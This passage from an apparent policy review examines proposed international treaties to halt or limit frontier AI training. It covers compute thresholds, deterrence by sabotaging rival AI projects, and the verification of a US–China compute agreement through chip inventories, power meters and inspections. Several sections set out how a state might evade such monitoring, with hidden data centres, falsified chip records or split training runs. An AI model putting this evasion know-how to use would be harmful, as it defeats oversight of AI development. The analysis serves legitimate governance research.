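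The treaty also depends on governments judging their own companies fairly. Security clearance requirements may limit an institute's deepest tests to models from its own country, with Americans testing American models and Chinese officials testing Chinese ones. The institutes would then have to accept one another's results. China is not in the existing international network of institutes, and it had no official national institute when the treaty was proposed, although five Chinese organisations did similar work between them.

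Test results will often be ambiguous. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model might answer exam questions about viruses and still be little help to an amateur trying to make one. Under the treaty, the developer has to convince the institutes that the risk is acceptable. On a strict reading, METR's October finding about Anthropic, that the risk was probably low but the evidence was poor, might have been enough to stop the company's training.

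The proposal leaves the institutes to choose a number for the threshold, decide how to count the operations and revise the number as needed, perhaps adding other measures. Earlier proposals range from Miotti and Wasil's 10²¹ operations to the 10²⁵ that the campaign group PauseAI prefers, a 10,000-fold difference. Miotti and Wasil wanted governments to review their number at least once a year, while other researchers have suggested doing so every couple of months. Leaving these decisions to the institutes would let the treaty keep up with the technology, but governments would have to ratify it without knowing which models it would cover.

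### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The second proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The proposal defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much further progress would produce one, so the draft forbids both building a superintelligence and work that moves substantially towards it. It treats any unauthorised AI development above its limits as an attempt to build a superintelligence.

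The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The agreement therefore aims for worldwide membership, although only the Council could amend it. Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, could accept the rules without formally joining, as it already does with nuclear inspections.

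The training rules have four parts:

| Training computation | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve; only listed techniques allowed |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³, to modify a model that existed before the agreement | Banned |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using these models but not train them much further. The coalition's technical body could grant exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine. It could also pause an approved training run if the model showed worrying abilities.

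To stop secret training, each country would have 120 days to move its larger groups of AI chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor them. The rule would apply to any group more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their theoretical speed would reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models, but would need permission to move the chips. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

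The limits on research are more unusual. Members would restrict work on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, spreading training across unmonitored sites, and improving AI chips. They would also ban funding, teaching and publishing the prohibited part of this research. A chemist could still develop an AI system for finding drugs.

Scher and colleagues think the research ban is enforceable because few people can do the work. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview these researchers, track where they work and protect whistleblowers. The draft's precedent is the American rule that information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it. AI would be harder to keep secret, since millions of people already know the basics and universities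 teach them.

A country accused of breaking the agreement would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These would include hacking an AI project, seizing its chips and, as a last resort, bombing its data centre. A member with credible evidence could take such action without waiting for the Council, which would review it afterwards. The other members would promise not to retaliate if the action was necessary and proportionate.

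A country that left the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its larger groups of chips. The remaining members could still attack it if it then worked towards superintelligence.

This might work against a small country, but it has a serious gap for the two largest members. The Council acts by consensus, and the draft makes no exception for a member under suspicion, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself, or even an inspection. The other could then respond only with unilateral pressure or force against a nuclear power. The promise not to retaliate is hard to believe in that situation, because an American president would be unlikely to accept a Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Texas, even if it was proportionate.

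The draft handles revision better because the head of the technical body could change the training thresholds immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. This process is much faster than renegotiating a treaty, though either superpower could still undo the change. All members would meet every three years to review the agreement.

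### Why both treaties count computation

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and testing a finished model comes too late to prevent its creation. Compute is a substitute that a developer can estimate before training. The other available measures are worse. For example, researchers have no standard way to measure the quality of training data, and a model's design is hard to express as a number.

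Computation also predicts ability fairly well on average. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports a correlation of more than 95 per cent between training compute and performance on standard benchmarks. That comparison covers models of very different sizes, so it is weak evidence of whether a particular model just above a threshold is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues accept this and use the threshold to choose which models to test, whereas under the MIRI draft crossing the upper threshold is itself a violation.

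Better algorithms weaken both designs. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would need only 10²² a little over four years from now. Sixteen H100s could then train it in a week, and no government could search every building that might contain 16 chips.

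Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. The estimate dates from before AI did a large share of the research at leading companies, so the current rate may well be higher.

This explains why the MIRI draft includes a research ban, which would otherwise look excessive. The conditional treaty has no such ban, so its institutes would have to keep lowering the threshold to catch models of the same ability. Each lower threshold would cover more developers, including some with far less money for audits than OpenAI or Google.

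Both treaties also have to deal with computation after the main training run. Developers improve a finished model with further training, which the MIRI draft limits. They can also let the model reason for longer before it answers, as OpenAI did with o1 in 2024. This uses more computation for each answer but adds nothing to the training total. Researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count this extra computation, and the conditional treaty leaves the decision to the institutes.

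The MIRI draft allows existing models to keep running because, in August 2025, they did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. That assumption now looks doubtful because METR concluded in November that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once such models exist, an agreement would have to control how people use them, which would require more invasive monitoring. The draft's logic still holds, but Scher and colleagues expected it to be sufficient only if governments acted soon, which governments have not done.

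### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a halt, such as advanced hacking, and because without verification each side would assume that the other was continuing in secret. They propose instead "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), in which states deter each other by threatening to disable any project that seems likely to give one of them control of a superintelligence.

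Suppose Chinese intelligence learns that an American project is close to superintelligence. If the Americans build it and keep control of it, they may be able to dominate China. If they lose control, China is in danger along with everyone else. China therefore has a reason to disable the project either way, and the United States, knowing this, has less reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the superpowers are already in this position and only need to recognise it.

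A state could begin by spying on an AI project and then secretly damage the training data or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre itself, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Moving the computers underground would offer limited protection, since construction could take three to five times as long and spies, hackers and saboteurs could still get in.

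Hendrycks and colleagues model their proposal on mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear superpower dared attack because the other could still destroy it. The United States and the Soviet Union protected this balance in 1972 with a treaty limiting missile defences, so that both stayed vulnerable. Similarly, they want governments to agree not to fortify their data centres. They also want governments to build the largest ones away from cities, explain in advance how they would respond to a threatening project, and allow inspections to prevent attacks on data centres that only run chatbots.

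However, nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens an attack before the rival has finished. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model to show why retaliation matters. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize for winning is greater than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here I is the cost of acting, D is the damage suffered if the strike fails, and π is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used. If I is 1 and D is 100, a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success is worthwhile for any prize above about 12. With a 10 per cent chance, the prize would have to exceed 910. Missiles hidden in submarines keep the chance of success low, so attacking is not worthwhile.

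In the paper's model of an AI race, the loser has no credible way to retaliate, so this restraint disappears. That is a strong assumption, because a country that lost the race would still have its nuclear missiles unless the winner's AI could find and disable nearly all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues consider both possibilities, and the old form of deterrence would survive if the winner's AI could not do this.

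### Red lines, detection and escalation

Deterrence requires each side to know what will provoke an attack. Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AIs carrying out fully automated AI research. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react, and that a country could approach the line in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. For instance, a model that gets better at ordinary programming probably also gets better at AI research.

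Moving the line earlier creates a different problem. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that the researchers interviewed were divided over whether red lines for automated research would work. One said that "the more concrete your red line", the less connected it becomes to the danger. Governments also don't know how a rival would respond to being attacked. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) treats as open questions how escalatory a strike on AI infrastructure would be and whether AI companies and their scientists would be lawful targets in wartime.

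Even a clear line is useless if nobody can see when a rival crosses it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which China buys chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistakes this for a race to superintelligence and sabotages it. A state that watches only chips could also make the opposite mistake and miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because it needed much less infrastructure than they expected. More spying would help, but a spy who can monitor a project can also steal from it, so the other side may see the spying as an attempt to win the race.

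Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A state could threaten other targets, such as ordinary data centres, to get inspections, but that would look a lot like blackmail.

Sabotage might also fail to stop a project. Developers can restart training from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI's essay describes tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other and both kept making progress. A few exercises can't establish what governments would do, but a delay seems a weak deterrent to a country that expects to gain lasting dominance. The attacker would then have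 to threaten wider damage, which would increase the risk of war.

MIRI is promoting its own treaty, but others share its doubts about mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford argues that AI lacks the clear red lines, visibility and reliable attribution that made nuclear deterrence effective. Wildeford also objects that it is unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation.

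The best defence of MAIM is that governments may turn to sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the original argument that capable states would probably threaten projects that endangered their survival, and that stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence risks escalation and would probably stop working as algorithms improve, but points out that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation. These are good reasons to prepare for sabotage and discuss it in advance, but they don't show that the resulting standoff would be stable.

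MAIM and the MIRI draft treaty are more alike in practice than they appear. The MIRI draft permits military strikes, and Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections and formal understandings between rivals. They disagree mainly about how early to set red lines and how much to agree in writing before anyone crosses them. MIRI's essay recommends earlier red lines, based on chip production and large concentrations of compute.

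### The case against restraint, and the replies

The best argument against any AI treaty is that a country could lose permanently if it kept its promise while its rival cheated, because the first country to control a superintelligence might keep its advantage indefinitely. Cheating on nuclear arms control was less dangerous. The START treaty of 1991 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union up to 6,000 deployed warheads each, so a few hidden ones would have changed little.

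Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a race, but they expect some officials to accept a chance of 10% or more of losing control of AI if the alternative is to fall behind. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. An American president who believed China was about to win might accept a far larger risk. The United States would also give up more than other countries under the MIRI draft, because it leads in AI.

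The number of parties makes agreement even harder. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived a few countries staying outside it, but by MIRI's reasoning, an AI treaty would fail if a single country built a superintelligence. As training gets cheaper, more countries will be able to try, and each can demand something in return for joining. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who think a treaty is infeasible in the near future because the policies of the United States, China and the EU differ so much and because ratification is slow. They also cite a 2022 study that found treaties more effective when they dealt with trade or finance and included enforcement, which is not encouraging for a security agreement.

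The most important reply to the sceptics is that a lead is worth having only if the leader can control what it builds. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should make governments stop. This won't persuade an official who thinks the real figure is close to zero, or who would rather take the risk than lose to China. But if both sides kept an agreement, the alternative to taking that risk would be that nobody builds a superintelligence, rather than a Chinese victory, and the risk would look much less reasonable. The sceptics' argument is therefore much weaker if each side could catch the other cheating in time.

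Getting enough countries to agree is also easier now than it may be later. Because the United States and China have most of the relevant computing power and the chip supply is concentrated, the two governments could agree first and then use access to chips to bring in other countries. Cheaper training would gradually weaken that leverage, which is a reason to negotiate early.

The sceptics are probably right that neither treaty could be adopted soon. The United States and China have not signed the September call for mandatory testing, which is a much smaller demand. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist, and outline a slower route. The two governments would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Later they would notify each other before major training runs, and they would negotiate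 limits only after that. A notification agreement would need just two signatures and would not require the United States to give up its lead, but each side would still want a way to detect runs that the other had not reported.

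## Checking a US–China agreement on computing power

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses a notification agreement as a test case for verification. Under this agreement, the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on covered chips. They would ban runs of that size unless the operator had declared them and accepted monitoring.

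Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, assumes that each government wants warning of the other's progress enough to accept some monitoring of its own. That makes sense if a short lead in AI brings only a temporary advantage. A government that expected its lead to become permanent would have no reason to warn anyone, and better monitoring would not change its mind. But some of the reluctance to make an agreement comes from doubt about the other side, which verification could help with. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too.

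### What a joint secretariat would do

Each government would pass a law requiring its AI labs, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records in a form that reveals any tampering. A secretariat under joint US–Chinese control would receive a narrow selection of those records and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring data. If they didn't match, the secretariat could ask for access.

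Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ operations and a Chinese company declares a 45-day run on 20,000 of the 30,000 chips that the inventory lists at a data centre. If the chips are H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed, the run will take about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power use of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts, so the declared run should draw about 20 megawatts. If the meters show 30 megawatts, the other 10,000 chips are running too, and in 45 days they could complete a second run above the threshold.

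The chips may just be in use to answer customers' questions, which the agreement allows. The secretariat would first ask for their records. If the records didn't settle the matter, it could request managed access, an inspection in which the host can shield unrelated equipment. Inspectors might want to see how the chips are connected, the traffic between them and some of the work they are doing. Daley points out that inspectors would also learn other things, such as how quickly the country can mobilise computing power and which facilities do national security work.

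The secretariat would have to work fast, because a training run can finish in a month and the developer can then copy the model anywhere. A system that finds the run only after it has finished provides "information, not a warning", as Daley puts it. Records would have to arrive during training, so the one-month detection goal that nuclear inspectors use for separated plutonium would be too slow. The two governments would also need to agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as extra inspections or the loss of market access.

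### A one per cent error

The whole arrangement depends on the chip inventory, and a small mistake there could hide an entire run. Ten thousand chips working for 30 days would perform:

10,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 10²⁵ operations

If a country has a million such chips, those 10,000 are one per cent of them, so a 99 per cent accurate inventory could miss every chip used in the run.

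The agreement should state the permitted error as an amount of computing power, not as a percentage. The United States has several times as much AI computing power as China, so with equal percentages China would have to tolerate more undetected computing power than the United States would. Even one per cent of ten million chips is 100,000, which is enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in a month.

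The secretariat also couldn't write off small discrepancies at the end of each year, because a thousand missing chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in about ten months. The records of what the listed chips do would have to be as accurate as the chip count.

Counting the chips at a declared site should be fairly easy. The errors would mostly come from undeclared chips, and there could be many of them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of China's computing power. Counting chips gave the equivalent of about 2.7 million H100s. The second estimate, based on how much work China's AI industry does, gave about 2.8 million. The two figures are very close, possibly by luck, as the second estimate's author admits, but the gap of 100,000 is ten times what the hidden run needs. The range is much wider for smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that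 smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. China's own government may not know the true figure.

Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leaves out of its totals for China. If a Chinese company did a run in a Malaysian data centre, for example, someone would have to declare it. Daley accepts that a real agreement would need other countries that host chips to cooperate.

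The American inventory would be easier to start. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the AI computing power it tracked worldwide at the end of 2025, so a few declarations would cover most American chips. The remaining chips are harder to account for. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect about a million to remain untraced after further work.

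New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies make them that monitors could follow each one from the factory to a data centre. The computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. An inventory would therefore go out of date within months unless monitors kept adding to it. But once tracking began, older, untracked chips would quickly become a smaller share of total computing power.

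Those older chips are the weak point. Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that as the amount of computation needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden data centres would be the first part of a verification system to fail. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, about the size of the 10,000-chip example. In one test, an automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10-megawatt figure rests on this one analysis, and intelligence agencies may well do better. But the pair could not rule out that a government could conceal a site with anywhere from 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

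A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would be easier to enforce, because a site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide. It would also let more capable models go undeclared.

Daley distinguishes hidden sites from another kind of evasion, in which a developer splits a training run among several companies or countries. The difficulty there is mainly in adding up the pieces and working out who is responsible. Better algorithms are a separate problem because they weaken any compute threshold, and no inventory can fix that.

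### People, proofs and equipment

In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues on AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper divides verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which it treats as complementary. The names roughly match methods that other researchers have described in more detail.

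Oversight relies on inspectors who visit data centres, auditors who read records, and staff who answer questions or report violations. It needs no new technology, but it does need access, and the people given access may also see secrets.

A proof lets a developer show that a claim is true while revealing as little else as possible. As an article in Lawfare explains, one party runs agreed code on its private data, and the other can confirm the result without seeing the data. For a training run, the developer could save snapshots of the model at regular intervals and give the secretariat a digital fingerprint of each one. Changing a snapshot later would change its fingerprint. Inspectors could then choose an interval at random, repeat the calculation from its first snapshot and check whether they reached the next one.

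Inspectors would need to repeat only a small part of the computation. Suppose a country falsifies the records of one per cent of its listed chips, the same 10,000 as in the training run above. If inspectors check 300 listed chips at random and can always recognise a false record, their chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. This works only for listed chips, so if the country left the 10,000 chips off its inventory, inspectors could check every listed chip and find nothing.

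Infrastructure means equipment that produces or checks the evidence, inside the chips or attached to them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one design, in which devices on the network cables record the data passing between chips. Separate computers with no outside connection then examine random samples of that data. Proofs often depend on equipment like this, because someone has to repeat the calculation on a machine that both countries trust.

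Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the problem according to what the monitors already know. For declared work, they have to check that the developer really did what it said, and that the model passed any tests the rules require. For undeclared work, they have to account for all the use of known data centres and make sure there are no hidden ones. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for this:

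| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in chips | Make chips log what they run, for confidential analysis | Each side may distrust the supplier; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Compare data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Estimate total chip use and compare it with the declared total | Needs trusted computers to repeat some of the work |
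| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Others can't easily check the findings |

They make the ambitious claim that a complete version of any layer could verify compliance by itself, so using several would catch cheating even if one failed. But they also say that people will probably be able to circumvent the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, and that it is unclear how well the human layers would work. A network tap also can't monitor a building nobody knows about. To find hidden sites, the secretariat would probably rely most on chip tracking, whistleblowers and whatever the two intelligence services chose to share.

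### Which methods exist now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Some mechanisms get different ratings for different versions. The ratings are Ansari's own reading of the published research, so secret work by governments or chip companies could be further along.

| Stage | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Usable now | On-site inspections, cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring |
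| Close to ready | Registries of chips, software that checks a chip's location |
| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant counters of operations, proofs of training, sealed processors that monitor a chip |
| Speculative | Locks that start a training run only when several governments approve |

The location check, for example, is nearly ready. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is within a certain distance. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million over several years. The secretariat could use it to find out where a chip was, but not what the chip was doing.

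Software can also classify what a cluster is doing from its power use and network traffic. When operators cooperated, classifiers recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. At that rate, a secretariat would misclassify about 50 of every 1,000 jobs it examined. Nobody has systematically tested the method on operators who are trying to fool it.

Operation counters need more development. The H100 already counts its own operations, but its designers intended the counters for debugging, and software can access them. A rival government would not accept a number that the chip's owner might have edited. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms need 18 months to four years of development, then another four years to spread widely enough. Other methods are also unfinished. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University, argues that cryptography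 can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This is true of small calculations, but for a frontier training run, Ansari reports that the strongest such proofs are still too inefficient and that the repeat-and-compare method is not yet provably secure.

Ansari therefore thinks the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. By the time they are ready, chip manufacturing may have spread to more countries, which would make it harder to get every manufacturer to build them in. Ansari expects this to happen between about 2032 and 2036.

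The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* is more optimistic and concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One reason for the difference is that countries would not have to wait for a new generation of chips under one of the Oxford schemes, which would install special-purpose devices in data centres and build a shared one that both sides had checked. For an agreement as modest as Daley's, this looks like the better route, although somebody would still have to build the devices and let a rival's engineers take them apart.

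Ansari argues that the devices only need to show signs of tampering, as an inspector's seal does, rather than be impossible to break. A government laboratory could probably defeat the protection on one chip, but a large training run needs thousands, and defeating the protection on that many would be impractical. The bigger risk is a flaw that someone builds into every chip or device at the factory. Each country would worry about this in the other's chips.

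### Why governments refuse inspections

Even good monitoring equipment is useful only if the country being inspected lets it in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom agree to limit their weapons because inspectors would also learn things that could help defeat them. Fear of cheating doesn't explain the reluctance, the paper argues, because a state could always prove its honesty by letting inspectors go everywhere.

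Their model makes this trade-off between transparency and security precise. Let τ be the chance that monitoring catches a cheating state in a given period, and λ the chance that its secret programme succeeds in that period. The model assumes that success gives the programme away, so the chance that cheating comes to light is

λ + τ(1 − λ)

If λ is 10 per cent and τ is 50 per cent, the chance of detecting cheating is 55 per cent. To deter cheating, that chance multiplied by what the state would lose if the deal collapsed must exceed the expected gain from cheating, which sets a minimum for τ. But better monitoring also exposes more secrets, and if τ is above some maximum, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the deal. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

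AI probably raises the minimum chance of detection needed to deter cheating, because cheating is more tempting if the winner might keep its lead for good. The assumption that a successful programme will reveal itself also fits AI badly, since a country could train a model and keep it secret. Detection would then depend more on monitoring.

Iraq shows what can happen when no level of inspection suits both sides. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so a thorough inspection would have helped anyone who wanted to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

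Turning inspectors away from a data centre could cause a similar mistake, since the refusal might conceal an undeclared run or a legal military project. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal itself as a violation. This would discourage refusals, but both countries would then need another way to protect legal secrets.

The trade-off is more severe for some technologies than for others. Daley draws here on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who describe dual-use technologies by their distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, which determines how closely monitors have to look. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets monitors will see.

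Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections. A battleship took years to build and looked like nothing else, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Aircraft were much harder to monitor, because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers, and only inspectors could have checked which it was building. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how few military supplies it had. The powers never agreed on limits for aircraft.

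Daley places large computing clusters somewhere between missile silos, which are easy to recognise and separate from civilian life, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon. This seems right for detection, since a cluster of 10,000 chips is a big industrial site. But AI looks closer to biotechnology in how closely civilian and security uses are mixed, because a single cluster may serve a bank, a research lab and an intelligence agency in the same week. The two countries could expose fewer unrelated secrets to inspectors by confining declared runs to data centres that did nothing else. They would still have to check the other data centres for undeclared runs, but perhaps with simpler devices.

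### Three inspections or seven

Governments also have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. According to Daley, Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The talks failed, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which would have needed inspections.

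Each government chose its number by judging how much risk it could accept and defend at home, and neither number came from a seismologist. Suppose the instruments left 50 unexplained tremors a year and one of them was a bomb. Three random inspections would have a 6 per cent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14 per cent chance. Intelligence about where to look could improve those odds, but no calculation could show that seven inspections were enough and three were not.

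Daley concludes from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable answers, and politicians choose within it. Some also use real uncertainty to block a treaty they dislike. For example, a country could in principle muffle an underground nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. Both sides of the debate over a test ban had technical arguments about this. Opponents assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what would happen to a country that got caught.

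An agreement on computing power would raise the same argument about how reliable detection must be. Someone would have to decide, for example, whether a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 10²⁵ FLOP training run within two weeks is good enough, and a senator who opposes the agreement can always describe a run that monitors might miss.

Coe and Vaynman put less weight on domestic politics. They think hawks can block agreements only because the trade-off is usually so severe that neither country will accept monitoring strict enough to satisfy the other's hawks. The two explanations are hard to separate in 1963, when inspections also raised fears of espionage. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic changes, such as new leadership or social unrest, can also make arms control possible, because a rival becomes less sure what to expect and seeks an agreement as a hedge.

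### Whether better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley's central claim is that these problems make each other worse. A country that fears espionage hands over less data. The other country is then less certain that the first is complying, critics there demand stricter checks, and stricter checks increase the fear of espionage. AI speeds up this cycle because it can extract more information from the same data. A series of routine compliance reports might reveal how often a lab runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and hiring records. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them again with the tools of 2030. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can "narrow the space for agreement".

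The Cold War gives good reason not to treat this as a general rule. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on nuclear weapons, but the similar SALT I talks later succeeded. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to satellites, which by then could count missile silos.

The treaty on intermediate-range missiles is the other example. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realised that they could not accept such inspections either. In the second round of talks the United States proposed permanent access to just one missile factory, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their military was objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect its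 strength. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

Better technology helped in both cases, but they differ somewhat from the situation Daley fears, in which a country hands over records and better analysis makes each one riskier to share. A satellite takes its pictures whether or not anyone signs a treaty, so signing gives away no extra secrets. The missile sensor revealed less than an inspector would have. Daley's claim is convincing for records that a country hands over, but Daley gives no example of a negotiation that failed because the instruments had improved. If AI mainly gets better at finding data centres from space, it should make an agreement easier to reach.

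This suggests designing equipment more like the missile sensor. A device in a data centre might report only that no undeclared run above 10²⁵ operations had taken place. Daley wants "filterability", which would let the inspected country check exactly what the device had collected, kept and sent. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of sensitive information in six limited verification tasks, but not yet in a whole system facing a hostile government. The secretariat could also act as a filter by seeing the details and telling each government only whether the other was complying. Coe and Vaynman think a third party can do this only if both sides trust it. A staff of American and Chinese officials might struggle to keep secrets from their own governments.

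### Testing before negotiating

Scientists could start work on verification methods before governments agree to anything. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body of specialists in detecting nuclear tests, spent two decades developing and trying out ideas later used in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. When negotiators finally wanted a complete ban, they already had tested methods to discuss. The group couldn't resolve the political disagreements, though, and the treaty has still not come into force.

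Daley thinks an AI version would need much shorter cycles and might begin with separate national exercises or unofficial ones. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, also consider verification research suitable for cooperation between rivals. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe checks on the location, users and uses of exported American chips that could start within about a year and could later help monitor an international agreement. China may be wary of tools that began as a way to enforce export controls against it.

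*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete system early, with enough legal authority to close the gaps quickly once governments want to. An exercise could show how large the gaps are. One team might hide a run of 10²⁵ operations among a cluster's ordinary work, while a second team tried to find the run before it finished. A third team could use the second team's data to learn as much as possible about the cluster's other work.

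## The Biological Weapons Convention and the plan to verify it with AI

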